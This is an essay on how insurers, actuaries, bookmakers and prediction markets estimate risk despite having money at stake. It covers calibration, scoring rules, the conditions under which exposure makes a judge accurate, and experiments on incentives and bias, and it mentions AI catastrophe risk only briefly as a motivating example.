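# Insurers, actuaries and betting markets as interested but accurate judges of risk

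## Interest, exposure and accuracy: the terms and the trades

Insurers and bookmakers put prices on uncertain events. An insurer takes a fixed payment now and promises to pay out if a house burns down or a policyholder dies. A bookmaker takes a stake and promises a larger sum if a particular horse or team wins. Both must estimate how likely the event is, and both can lose money if they estimate badly. Other people use their figures too. Courts use life insurers' tables to value an injured person's future losses, and sports forecasters use betting odds as a benchmark for their own models. Similar figures would be valuable for the catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, because there is no record of past losses to count and the companies that build the systems profit if other people think they are safe.

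This trust seems at odds with the ordinary rule that a judge of any kind should stand aside if they have money in the matter. Under 28 U.S.C. § 455, a federal judge must withdraw from any case in which he knows he has a financial interest in a party, and the statute defines that interest to include ownership "however small". Carl Barbier, who heard the litigation over the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, could keep the case although he held debentures, which are interest-paying loans, in companies involved. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* explains that "even a single share" of Halliburton or Transocean would have forced him out. Because any ownership disqualifies a judge, nobody has to work out whether one share would influence him.

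An American railway trial shows both suspicion of interested people and acceptance of an insurer's figures. In September 1881 a car of the Vicksburg and Meridian Railroad left the track over a worn-out rail and injured a passenger named Putnam. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vicksburg and Meridian Railroad Company v. Putnam* (1886), the trial judge told the jury that if the section-master responsible for that stretch of track had overlooked a rotten tie, he would be "strongly tempted to conceal it". The judge also said that Putnam's account of his lost earnings deserved the same weight as testimony from any other "party at interest". The jury had a life table that, according to one life insurer's agent, another life insurer used in its business. It gave a man of 49, Putnam's age at the accident, a further 21.6 years to live. The judge did not tell the jurors to discount the table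 because of its origin. The railroad, which stood to pay more for every year in the table, never argued that it was not a standard one. On appeal the Supreme Court held that such tables were competent evidence, though not an absolute guide, and disapproved of the instruction that the company was bound to pay Putnam an annuity for his full life expectancy.

American courts still admit mortality tables as evidence. Rule 803(17) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party introduce market reports, directories and similar compilations without calling the compiler as a witness, and *Market Reports; Commercial Lists* counts mortality tables among them. The drafting committee's note, printed in the U.S. Code (2021), bases the exception on the public's general reliance on such compilations and on "the motivation of the compiler to foster reliance by being accurate", which is a commercial motive.

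Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports forecasting*, compared forecasts for between 678 and 837 games over three seasons of the top German football league. Betting odds did as well as prediction markets, and both strongly outperformed tipsters, who publish predictions but need not back them with money. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of having money at stake, because odds also draw on the opinions of many bettors, while a tipster may have only his own.

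### Two kinds of interest

The distrust and the trust are consistent because there are two ways of having money at stake. A company that makes heaters has an interest in buyers believing the heaters are safe, since that belief raises its sales whether or not the heaters catch fire. An insurer that sells fire cover to the heaters' owners has an interest in the true number of fires, since it sets its premium on its own estimate and pays if there are more. The money a judge of risk would lose if their own estimate proved wrong is that judge's exposure.

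If public opinion changed while the number of fires stayed the same, the manufacturer's income would change at once, but the insurer's claims would not. Judge Barbier's hypothetical share would have put him in the manufacturer's position, because his own ruling could have changed the share's price. A life insurer, by contrast, cannot make its customers live longer by publishing a higher life expectancy.

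There is a good rival explanation for the trust in Putnam's table. The insurer was not a party to the lawsuit and used the table for its ordinary business, so perhaps the jury could rely on it simply as an outsider's figure, regardless of the insurer's exposure. The case cannot settle which explanation is right, because the insurer both gained nothing from what this jury believed and lost money in its own business if the table was wrong. In its note, the committee does rely on motive for commercial compilations. In the next paragraph, on scholarly treatises, it relayed a different argument, that their writers are impartial, can be exposed for inaccuracy, and have their reputations at stake.

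The idea that a stake reveals something about a belief is much older than the American rules. In a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* reprinted in Econlib's *Advantage Kant* (2011), Immanuel Kant called betting the usual touchstone of whether a person is firmly convinced or merely persuaded. He describes a confident man who will bet one ducat but, when asked to bet ten, notices for the first time that he may be mistaken. The size of the bet therefore matters as well as the fact of it, and a judge can be more or less exposed.

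One firm can have both kinds of interest, as the railroad did. Derailments cost it money, so its directors needed to know where to expect them. In 1877 its superintendent told them that the busiest part of the line had about 35 miles of iron rail that had been in use for more than 25 years and needed the closest attention to prevent accidents. In 1880 he reported 25 miles of iron that had been in service for 42 years and was "almost entirely worn out". Before the jury, where it stood to gain by being believed, the company blamed the broken rail on a "secret defect". The Supreme Court allowed Putnam to use the superintendent's reports against the railroad.

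An insurer that underestimates claims still has to pay them. But it gains if the regulator who must approve its rates believes that claims will be high, or if shareholders believe that its reserve, the money set aside for expected claims on policies already sold, is large enough. It therefore matters whether a figure taken from an insurer is one it trades on or one it shows to somebody else. Even a figure it trades on deserves trust only under certain conditions, such as losses arriving while the insurer is still in business to pay them.

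### Who pays for a wrong estimate

An insurer collects premiums from many people and pays the claims of a few. Suppose it covers 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each and believes that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year. It expects ten fires, costing $3 million, and needs $300 from every owner before any other costs. If the true chance is 1.5 in 1,000, it should expect fifteen fires and a shortfall of $1.5 million. The shortfall comes out of the insurer's capital, which belongs to its shareholders or, in a mutual insurer, to the policyholders. If the capital runs out, claimants receive less than they are owed unless a guaranty fund, usually financed by other insurers, makes up the difference. If the insurer overestimates the chance of fire, the error costs it nothing at first. The owners overpay until a rival with a better estimate offers them a lower price.

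Actuaries make the estimates. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS, 1988), the American professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, defined an insurance rate as "an estimate of the expected value of future costs". It withdrew the statement in 2020 and reinstated it in 2021 as a reference for rates that American regulators oversee. According to the society, underwriters, marketing staff, lawyers and finance staff also have a part in setting the price. An actuary may lose a job or a reputation over a bad estimate, but the insurer pays the claims, so the actuary's exposure is indirect.

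A reinsurer sells insurance to insurers. A typical contract might oblige it to pay whatever part of one hurricane's claims falls between $500 million and $1 billion. If the reinsurer underestimates the risk of hurricanes, its shareholders bear the loss, and the insurer has paid too little for its cover. But such hurricanes are rare, so a reinsurer can sell cover too cheaply for many years before a storm exposes the mistake.

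A bookmaker posts odds and takes the other side of every bet. If the odds on a team are too generous, skilled bettors back that team and the bookmaker pays out more often than the odds allowed for. But Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, describe the bookmaker's objective as making the same profit whatever the result. A bookmaker can achieve this even with inaccurate odds if it attracts the right amount of money on every outcome, and the bettors who took the worse odds then pay for the error.

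Participants in a prediction market trade with one another rather than with a bookmaker. Their contracts pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% chance. The operator usually charges a fee and holds no position, so the losing traders pay the winners. Betting exchanges apply the same principle to sport. *Prediction accuracy of different market structures* (2010) compares a major exchange with bookmakers over 5,478 matches in the five largest European football leagues. The exchange was more accurate. A bettor who used the bookmakers only when their odds were more generous than the exchange's would have earned above-average returns, and in some cases an outright profit at the bookmakers' expense.

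### Calibration, and telling cases apart

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated chances imply. For example, about 10% of the events given a 10% chance should happen. A single event can hardly show whether a forecaster is calibrated, so checking takes many forecasts. This is one reason life insurers are easier to check than hurricane reinsurers.

A calibrated forecaster can also be useless. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine that it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a tipster who gives every horse in a ten-horse race a 10% chance is right on average, because one horse in ten wins, but nobody could use his figures to choose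 a horse. He lacks discrimination, the ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that a constant forecast for football can likewise be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination.

The Brier score measures both abilities together. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so a lower score is better. In the ten-horse race the flat forecast costs 0.9² = 0.81 on the winner and 0.1² = 0.01 on each of the nine losers, which makes 0.90 in all, or 0.09 per horse. Now take a better-informed tipster who gives the favourite 40% and the other nine about 6.7% each, and suppose that these chances are correct. His average score is 0.08. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts that add up to it:

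Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated chance and how often the events given that chance happened. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among events that received the same forecast. Both tipsters have a calibration score of zero, so the whole improvement from 0.09 to 0.08 comes from refinement. A bettor could use this improvement, though it looks small.

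Calibration alone is a weak test of knowledge. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score instead.

Insurers face the same problem when they decide how finely to sort their customers. A motor insurer that charges every driver the average cost is calibrated, but it will lose its careful drivers to any rival that can identify them. CAS advises actuaries to divide their data into groups with similar characteristics, but warns that at some point the groups become too small to give credible patterns. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the general point that more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated.

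### The probability inside a price

Insurers rarely publish the chance they assign to a loss, so an outsider who wants it has to work backwards from the premium. Take a factory with a 1% chance each year of a fire that costs $100 million. Its expected loss, the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size and then summed, is 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million a year. If the insurer charges $3 million, the premium is three times the expected loss, and the extra $2 million is the loading. Part of the loading covers claims settlement, brokers' commissions, administration and taxes. CAS also has actuaries add a charge to the profit provision for the risk that costs will vary randomly around the expected figure, and a charge to the contingency provision for the risk that they will differ from it systematically.

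An outsider who divides the $3 million premium by the $100 million of cover gets 3%, three times the insurer's own estimate. The same premium would suit an insurer that put the chance at 2% and added $1 million, or one that put it at 0.5% and added $2.5 million. A premium on its own is closer to a ceiling on the insurer's estimate than to the estimate itself. The estimate can even be above that ceiling, because an insurer invests premiums until claims fall due, and CAS tells actuaries to take that income into account. Where claims arrive slowly, a premium can be lower than the expected loss and still be profitable. Putnam's jury had an example of how much time matters in a second table, which valued an income of $1 a year for the rest of a 49-year-old's life at $10.82. That is about half the total of a dollar for each of his 21.6 expected years, and most of the gap is interest.

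Odds are easier to read, because a bookmaker quotes a price on every possible result. Decimal odds are the total that a winning bettor gets back for each pound staked, so one divided by the odds gives the implied probability. Here is a football match with a clear favourite:

| Result | Decimal odds | Implied probability | Divided by the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home win | 1.70 | 58.8% | 55.3% |
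| Draw | 3.40 | 29.4% | 27.6% |
| Away win | 5.50 | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| Sum | | 106.4% | 100% |

Exactly one of the three results must happen, so the true chances add up to 100%. The surplus of 6.4 points is the overround, the source of the bookmaker's profit. If bettors stake £588 on the home win, £294 on the draw and £182 on the away win, the bookmaker takes in £1,064 and pays out about £1,000 whatever the result.

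The last column converts the odds into probabilities in the simplest way, by dividing each implied probability by the sum of all of them. This assumes that a bettor's expected loss per pound is the same whichever result they back, about 6p in this match. Goto and colleagues call the assumption naive, because bettors tend to lose less per pound on likely winners than on unlikely ones (the favourite-longshot bias), and they propose better conversions. For a match like this, the simple method is a fair first approximation.

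The bookmaker's margin also protects it from its own mistakes. If the home side's true chance were 57% rather than 55.3%, a bettor who knew this would still get back only 0.57 × 1.70 = 97p on average for each pound, so the bookmaker would still profit. Spann and Skiera found that the German state-owned bookmaker's 25% fee was high enough that none of the forecasts they compared would have earned a bettor a systematic profit. With a fee of about 12%, or none, a bettor who followed the prediction market on selected games would have made a systematic profit.

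## The argument that paying for errors makes a judge accurate

The argument that having money at stake often makes a judge accurate is that an unskilled forecaster who stands to lose money eventually goes bankrupt. Taleb and Sandis (2013) make this claim in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, where they also claim that a forecaster who is shielded from losses stays in business and adds to the risks that other people bear. They propose that anyone whose actions might harm others should bear some of the damage, a rule they call necessary but "perhaps not sufficient". Having money at stake does not always make a judge accurate, because a bookmaker with a wide enough margin can survive its mistakes.

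Suppose 1,000 people each want a year's cover against a loss of $10,000, and the true chance of a claim is 2%. The expected loss is $200 a policy, which is the fair premium ignoring the insurer's costs. An insurer whose actuaries put the chance at 1% charges $100. It collects $100,000 and expects ten claims, but it gets about twenty, pays out about $200,000 and loses about $100,000. It avoids a loss only if there are ten or fewer claims, and the chance of that is about 1% if claims are independent.

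Another insurer puts the chance at 3% and charges $300. It would never learn of the mistake from its claims, because it would make $100 a policy if its customers stayed. But they leave, because a rival with a better estimate sells the same cover for $220 and still expects to earn $20 a policy. Even this rival will lose money in more than one year in four, when it gets 23 claims or more, so a single bad year is weak evidence of a bad estimate.

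### Six conditions

Both inaccurate insurers in the example pay for their errors because six conditions hold. Real markets often lack one or more of these conditions.

*Two-sided cost* means that errors in both directions cost the judge money. If only underestimates are costly, the judge does best to overestimate every risk. An insurer without rivals is in this position, for instance when the law requires people to buy cover and only one firm sells it. It can charge $300 indefinitely and earn more than an accurate insurer would.

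The cost must also reach the person who makes the estimate, because that person decides how much care to take. This *personal cost* is often missing inside a firm, where an employee makes the estimate and the shareholders pay for it. Taleb and Sandis point out that corporate managers collect bonuses for good years and do not pay reverse bonuses for bad ones. They model a manager who receives a share of each year's profit until the first loss ends the arrangement. If F is the chance that a year is profitable, then:

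expected number of bonuses = F / (1 − F)

Suppose an underwriter sells one $100 million policy a year for $1 million when the chance of a claim is 2%, and keeps a tenth of any profit. The firm loses $1 million a year on average, but the underwriter can expect 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 bonuses before the first claim, worth $4.9 million. A colleague on the same bonus terms runs a sounder business that earns $1 million in four years out of five and loses $1 million in the other. The colleague makes the firm $600,000 a year on average but can expect only four bonuses before the first loss, worth $400,000. Collecting 49 bonuses would take longer than a working life, but even over a ten-year career the first underwriter can expect about nine and the colleague fewer than four.

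*Timely losses* come soon and often enough to teach the judge or to put the judge out of business. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, a paper on how competition selects among firms, observes that people can learn by trial and error only if they can tell whether a trial succeeded, and that a changing environment prevents them from telling. Losses can also be too rare. The insurer with 1,000 underpriced policies discovers its mistake within a year, while the underwriter with only one has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim.

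*Ability to pay* means that the judge can pay the whole loss. If the insurer that charges $100 has only $30,000 of capital, its owners lose $30,000 and its claimants, or a guaranty fund, bear the other $70,000. The owners' loss is capped, so they would have lost the same $30,000 if the true chance had been 5%. Beyond a certain point, they have no financial reason to care how bad the risk is.

Competitors can reveal one another's mistakes only if they do not all make the same one. This condition of *no common error* fails when insurers rely on the same data or the same model. If every insurer believed the chance was 3%, customers would find no price much below $300 and would have no reason to think $300 too high. Alchian compares competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". He says errors spread because managers who cannot tell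 which decisions will be profitable imitate successful firms, which also spares them decisions that would be "inexcusable" if they went wrong. In the example, twenty claims instead of thirty would soon make somebody suspicious, so a common error lasts longest where claims are rare or slow to arrive.

*Open competition* means that anyone who disagrees with a price can trade against it or undercut it. Insurance markets usually allow only undercutting. A rival with a licence and enough capital can undercut a premium of $300. But a stranger who knows that $100 is too low cannot profit from knowing this, because insurance law generally lets people buy cover only against losses they would themselves suffer. On a betting exchange, the stranger could take the other side of the bet.

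### Bets and scoring rules as measures of belief

An insurer only sells at its price, so overpricing costs it nothing unless it has rivals. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that probabilities are personal degrees of expectation, used a bet that penalizes pricing too high or too low, even without rivals. As Berkovitz describes it in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, a person states how likely an event is, which fixes the price of a ticket that pays out if it happens, and a bookmaker then decides whether the person has to buy or sell at that price. Someone who thinks the event has a 2% chance values a ticket that pays $10,000 at $200. If they name $300, they may have to buy the ticket for $100 more than they think it is worth, and if they name $100, they may have to sell it for $100 less.

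De Finetti later had doubts about this method, because the presence of a bookmaker gives people a reason to misstate their beliefs. Someone who thinks the chance is 2%, but knows that the bookmaker thinks it is 4%, can name $390 and expect the bookmaker to buy. He came to prefer a variant of the Brier score, which needs no opponent. The person states a probability and pays the score as a penalty. For someone who believes that the chance is q but states p, the expected penalty is:

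q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the person states, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call any payment rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the practical difficulties in a 1971 paper, which Sono (2006) quotes at length in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Large stakes make an expert think hard before answering, but they also distort the answer, because people do not value a large gain in exact proportion to its size and may change their answer to avoid a painful loss. Savage hoped that small or even symbolic payments would work better. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) likewise warn in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* that the procedures proposed for recovering people's beliefs depend on strong additional assumptions.

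Savage expected "insuperable difficulties" in paying experts to reveal their true probabilities for very unlikely events, such as those with odds of one in a million. The incentive to be accurate about such events is weak. Suppose an expert believes that the chance is one in a million but states one in a thousand, and the penalty is $1 million times the Brier score. The misstatement costs the expert about $1 on average. To make it cost $1,000, the penalty would have to be $1 billion times the score. The expert would then owe nearly $1 billion if the event occurred, which almost no expert could pay.

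Savage also pointed out that following advice can prevent anyone from testing it. If a geologist tells an oil company that a site is dry, the company does not drill and nobody finds out whether the geologist was right. The insurer that charges $300 has the same problem, because it never sees the claims of the customers who left. Savage thought that giving the geologist a small share of the company's profits and losses might help, since this works like a scoring rule if the company acts on the geologist's probabilities. But he added that an employed expert wants to appear worthy of promotion, which is different from being worthy of it.

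A bet can show that a belief is sincere, but a sincere belief may be wrong. *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity* (Dawid, 2018) quotes a 1962 remark in which de Finetti maintained that no fact can prove or disprove a belief, yet was willing to let comparisons between stated probabilities and what happened influence his later judgement. Such comparisons require verifiable events. Berkovitz notes that nobody settles a bet on an event that cannot be verified, so an irrational bettor never loses money on it.

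### Three routes to accuracy

Having money at stake can lead to accurate estimates in three ways: the judge tries harder, bad judges go broke, or a price combines what many people know. Each requires different conditions.

| Condition | The judge tries harder | Bad judges go broke | Prices pool information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-sided cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal cost | Yes | No | Yes |
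| Timely losses | For learning | Yes | No |
| Ability to pay | Yes | Only if others would rescue the firm | Yes |
| No common error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open competition | To make overpricing costly | Yes | Yes |

Effort helps most when the judge can find out something that others cannot. Taleb and Sandis praise a law in Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector, so the threat falls on the one person who can easily prevent the collapse. Effort is less useful when nobody knows the answer. It can also coexist with overconfidence, and Taleb and Sandis concede that some overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk because of it. Experiments can test how much higher stakes improve judgement.

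Bad judges can go broke without anyone learning anything. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only people still travelling are on that road, and an onlooker might think they chose it wisely. This process depends on variety, because if everyone had picked the same wrong road, nobody would have got through. It does not require an actuary to lose money over a bad estimate, since the insurer closes anyway, but the actuary may then take the same methods to another firm.

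Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied this kind of selection mathematically, asking who survives in the long run in an economy where beliefs differ. When markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible future event, survival depends only on people's beliefs and how much weight they give to the future. Other things being equal, the market favours those who did not rule out the truth at the start and who learn from evidence in the standard Bayesian way. When markets are incomplete, this result can fail, because preferences can also affect who survives. Insurance markets are far from complete. For example, a stranger who thinks a premium is too low cannot bet against it.

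Prices can also be accurate because they combine what many people know. In a later paper, Blume and Easley treat learning from prices as a separate subject from market selection. Savage described a simple form of pooling, in which a decision-maker averages several experts' probabilities. If 100 people estimate a chance and their independent errors are typically one percentage point, the error of their average is typically a tenth of a point, but averaging does not reduce any error they all share. Pooling does not need past losses, so it is the only one of the three routes that could work well for an event that has never happened. It still requires somebody who knows something about the event and can trade on it.

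### Cheaper ways to survive than being right

Insurers can often stay in business without an accurate estimate. The insurer that believes in a 1% chance could add a loading of $150, charge $250 and earn $50 a policy despite its mistake. It could keep its premium at $100 but pay no more than $2,500 on any claim, which would cut its expected claims to $50 a policy. It could reprice every year. After losing $100,000 in the first year, it could charge $250 and recover the money over the next two if its customers stayed. It could pass 90% of its premiums and claims to a reinsurer, which would then bear $90,000 of the $100,000 loss. It could also add an exclusion, which means the policy does not pay for a named kind of loss. If faulty batteries caused half the claims, excluding them would make $100 the fair premium, even though the insurer had learned nothing about batteries.

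Open competition limits some of these substitutes. A rival that charges $220 for full cover would take customers from an insurer that charged $250 or paid only a quarter of each loss. But competition does little if every insurer adopts the same exclusion, and when an insurer buys reinsurance, the question remains whether the reinsurer is accurate.

A better reply is that an outsider can often see the insurer's substitutes for accurate estimates. The policy states its limit, exclusions and length, and the insurer may disclose how much risk it has reinsured. Its estimate deserves trust only for the part of the risk it keeps, and only while it cannot change the price. A life insurer that fixes a premium for thirty years has more reason to estimate carefully than one that can raise the premium every year.

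### Survivors and luck

The insurers now in business are a selected group. Some insurers closed because their estimates were bad, and some that survived were merely lucky. Alchian illustrates the role of luck with a model from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Alchian concludes that a firm's long life proves nothing until one knows how many firms started and what risks they took.

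The same thing can happen with insurance. If 1,000 firms each sold one policy a year at half the fair premium, with a 2% chance of a claim, and their risks were independent, about 817 would have no claims after ten years and would have made a profit every year. An outsider who studied only those firms would conclude that their price was right. Taleb and Sandis add that apparent success attracts more money, so the bets are often largest when the loss comes. Their example is IndyMac, an American firm that failed in the subprime crisis after its risks had grown for years without losses.

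Luck explains much less where claims are frequent. The insurer with 1,000 policies at $100 has a 1% chance of avoiding a loss in one year and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding one two years running. A motor insurer that has survived for decades against open competition has therefore probably estimated its claims well. This reasoning doesn't apply to kinds of risk that insurers have only just started to cover, because those who judge them badly have not yet had time to go broke.

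A judge's current holdings can be more informative than past results. Taleb and Sandis advise people to ask forecasters what is in their portfolios instead of what they think. Ten years later, when Taleb was in a dispute with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, his critics challenged his side to disclose how its strategies for hedging against extreme events had performed. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) answers that trading records "are not like points in soccer games", particularly when they can hide the risk of rare large losses. This answer is compatible with the advice to ask about portfolios, because a portfolio shows what its owner would lose from a mistake, which past results do not show.

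### Profitable prices that are not calibrated

Insurers aim to make money, and they can do so without calibrated probabilities. A low estimate with a large loading can produce the same premium as a high estimate with a small one, so two insurers could both charge $240 and earn the same profit even if neither estimated the probability correctly.

Even so, competition limits how wrong their probabilities can be. If expected claims plus costs were well above $240, the insurers would lose money and eventually raise the premium or close. If they were well below it, a rival could charge less. Suppose a price of $240 has lasted for years with frequent claims and open competition, and an outsider knows only that costs and a normal profit come to between $20 and $60 a policy. The outsider can infer that expected claims are between about $180 and $220, which puts the chance of a claim between 1.8%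 and 2.2%. The range is much wider where the loading is large and uncertain, as it was for the factory's fire cover.

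## Do higher stakes reduce bias? Experiments and field studies

If money at stake makes a judge try harder, people should judge better when a right answer earns them more. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same problem and offering one group more money. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 such experiments in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* and found that higher pay most often had no effect on average performance.

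Pay helped most where people could do better just by concentrating. In one memory experiment, participants learned nouns paired with digits and later recalled 55% of the nouns worth five cents to them and 18% of those worth one cent. In another, participants studied 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those paid for each correct item recalled 12.0 checks and the others recalled 9.8. But when they only had to recognize the checks in a new list, the paid group scored 16.3 and the others 15.8.

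Robert Ashton's experiment on bond ratings is closer to an insurer's work. He asked people to predict companies' ratings from three measures of their finances, and offered some of them a chance at a prize worth about $120 in 1997 money. The prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.6 to 5.6. Feedback raised it almost as much, and having to justify the ratings in writing raised it slightly less than feedback did. Other participants, who were given a score that helped them predict the rating, got 6.4 right without the prize and 6.0 with it. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that results like this occur because people who are paid to be accurate try to improve on a good formula and make it worse. For predictions that combine several pieces of information, they count two results in which pay helped and four in which it hurt.

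Their general explanation is that higher pay increases effort, but effort improves performance only if the person has the right knowledge, which they call cognitive capital. Extra effort does little for someone who already does a task well, and someone who doesn't know the method can't find it by concentrating. They estimate that one session of practice improves performance about as much as tripling the pay, or more. They acknowledge that they did not choose the studies at random, and that a count of "no effect" results can hide small effects that each experiment was too small to detect.

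### A month's income for a right answer

Most of the payments in those experiments were small, perhaps too small to matter. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this in 2019 with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus. A random draw then decided whether a right answer in the second part could earn $1.30 or $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

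The questions covered four well-known errors. One is ignoring the base rate, which means judging how likely something is without allowing for how common it is. For example, 1% of women screened at 40 have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because healthy women are so much more numerous, but most people give a far higher figure. Another problem asks which cards to turn over to check an "if P then Q" rule. The cognitive reflection test has questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 shillings, not 10.)

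| Problem | Right with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus | Largest gain the data allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive reflection test | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Card rule, as checking drinkers' ages | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

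Only the gain on the reflection test was statistically significant. The fourth error was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an arbitrary number. Here the number was derived from the student's phone number and birth year, and each extra point in it raised the estimate by about half a point, whichever bonus was on offer. An earlier experiment in Camerer and Hogarth's review found that pay weakened anchoring, so the evidence is mixed.

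The students tried harder for the larger bonus, spending about 40% longer on each question. But across all the answers, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of being right. The students also didn't realize how badly they were doing. On the base-rate problems, their average confidence was 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, though about four in five of their answers were wrong.

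Enke and colleagues also asked 68 people, most of them researchers in experimental economics, to predict the results, and offered $100 for the most accurate prediction. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. More than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the true result, and nine in ten of those were too high.

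Ignoring the base rate would be an expensive mistake for an insurer, whose business depends on knowing how common losses are. The Nairobi result probably does not mean that insurers make this mistake, because an insurer that loses money can hire someone who knows the method, unlike a student alone at a computer for an hour. Camerer and Hogarth apply the same caveat to their whole review, since laboratory experiments hold people's knowledge fixed and so may understate what incentives do over years, when people can take classes, seek advice and practise. Exposure may improve a firm's estimates mainly by giving it a reason to acquire expertise, and that reason is weaker where nobody has the expertise to sell.

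### Wanting one answer to be true

An honest judge who wants a particular answer may lean towards it without noticing. To measure this, Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price, which could be between £4,000 and £16,000. He told half the students they were farmers, who earned more if the price turned out high, and half they were bakers, who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups also received a bonus for accuracy, set by a proper scoring rule.

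The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Students who disliked risk had a reason to lean toward predicting a price that was bad for them, so that if it came true, the bonus for accuracy would help make up for it. Mayraz excluded 13 students who admitted to adjusting their predictions. With them included, the gap was £390.

Some economists think that people choose how far to deceive themselves, balancing the pleasure of a hopeful belief against what it will cost them. In the best-known theory of this kind:

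gap between the groups ∝ (stake in the price × uncertainty) / accuracy bonus

If that were right, a bonus five times as large would cut the gap to a fifth. Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 in some sessions and found no reduction. The data were consistent with a rival theory in which the gap depends only on the stake and the uncertainty, not on the bonus. As both theories predict, the gap was wider on charts that the students found harder to read. Students who were more confident in their predictions were also more biased. The sums were small, however, and even the £5 bonus was less than half of what a student could earn from the price itself.

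Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found that paying people for accuracy sometimes reduces wishful thinking. In four experiments, 1,116 people had to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were worse at identifying the threatening patterns, especially when the image was ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced this wishful thinking only where accuracy depended on effort. That would fit Mayraz's result if studying a price chart for longer does little to help people predict the price.

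Like the bakers, the managers of an insurer that has already sold hurricane cover have a stake in the outcome, because they want a quiet season. That wish may distort their forecasts most where the evidence is thin. A rival that has sold no such cover does not share the wish, which is another reason open competition matters.

### Loan officers, bank chiefs and their own houses

Professionals might respond to money differently from students. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had loan officers at Indian banks assess loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers with strong rewards and penalties examined the applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. The improvement was smaller when the pay came later or when the officers were protected from losses. The timing of pay and exposure to losses are versions of two of the six conditions,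 timely losses and ability to pay.

Money can also weaken a bias. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires tended to decide the opposite way after a run of similar decisions, as if the streak had to end. The tendency was stronger where the incentive to be accurate was weaker. A loan officer can correct this error by judging each application on its merits, so this is one of the tasks in which more effort improves accuracy.

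In the American housing crash, people with far more at stake faced a question that most of them could not answer by trying harder. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) examined nearly a hundred banks and found that those whose chief executives held more of their own wealth in the bank did no better in the crisis, with some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares in anticipation of the crash, and they lost about $30 million on average.

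Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, traced the personal home purchases and sales of middle managers who packaged mortgages into bonds for investors. If the managers had known in 2004–2006 that house prices were about to fall, they should have sold, rented or at least put off buying a larger house. On average they did none of this, and they were no more cautious than lawyers or stock analysts who did not work on housing. Some groups of managers bought especially aggressively.

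Both studies help to separate honest error from deceit. A banker might have sold bad mortgage bonds to other people because he was lying or because he was mistaken, and the sales alone would look the same. His decisions about his own shares and house are better evidence of what he believed. The house is the better test of the two, because a chief executive who sells shares may frighten investors, and many banks expected their executives to hold some. Nobody would have read a bond manager's move to a rented flat as a signal about his firm.

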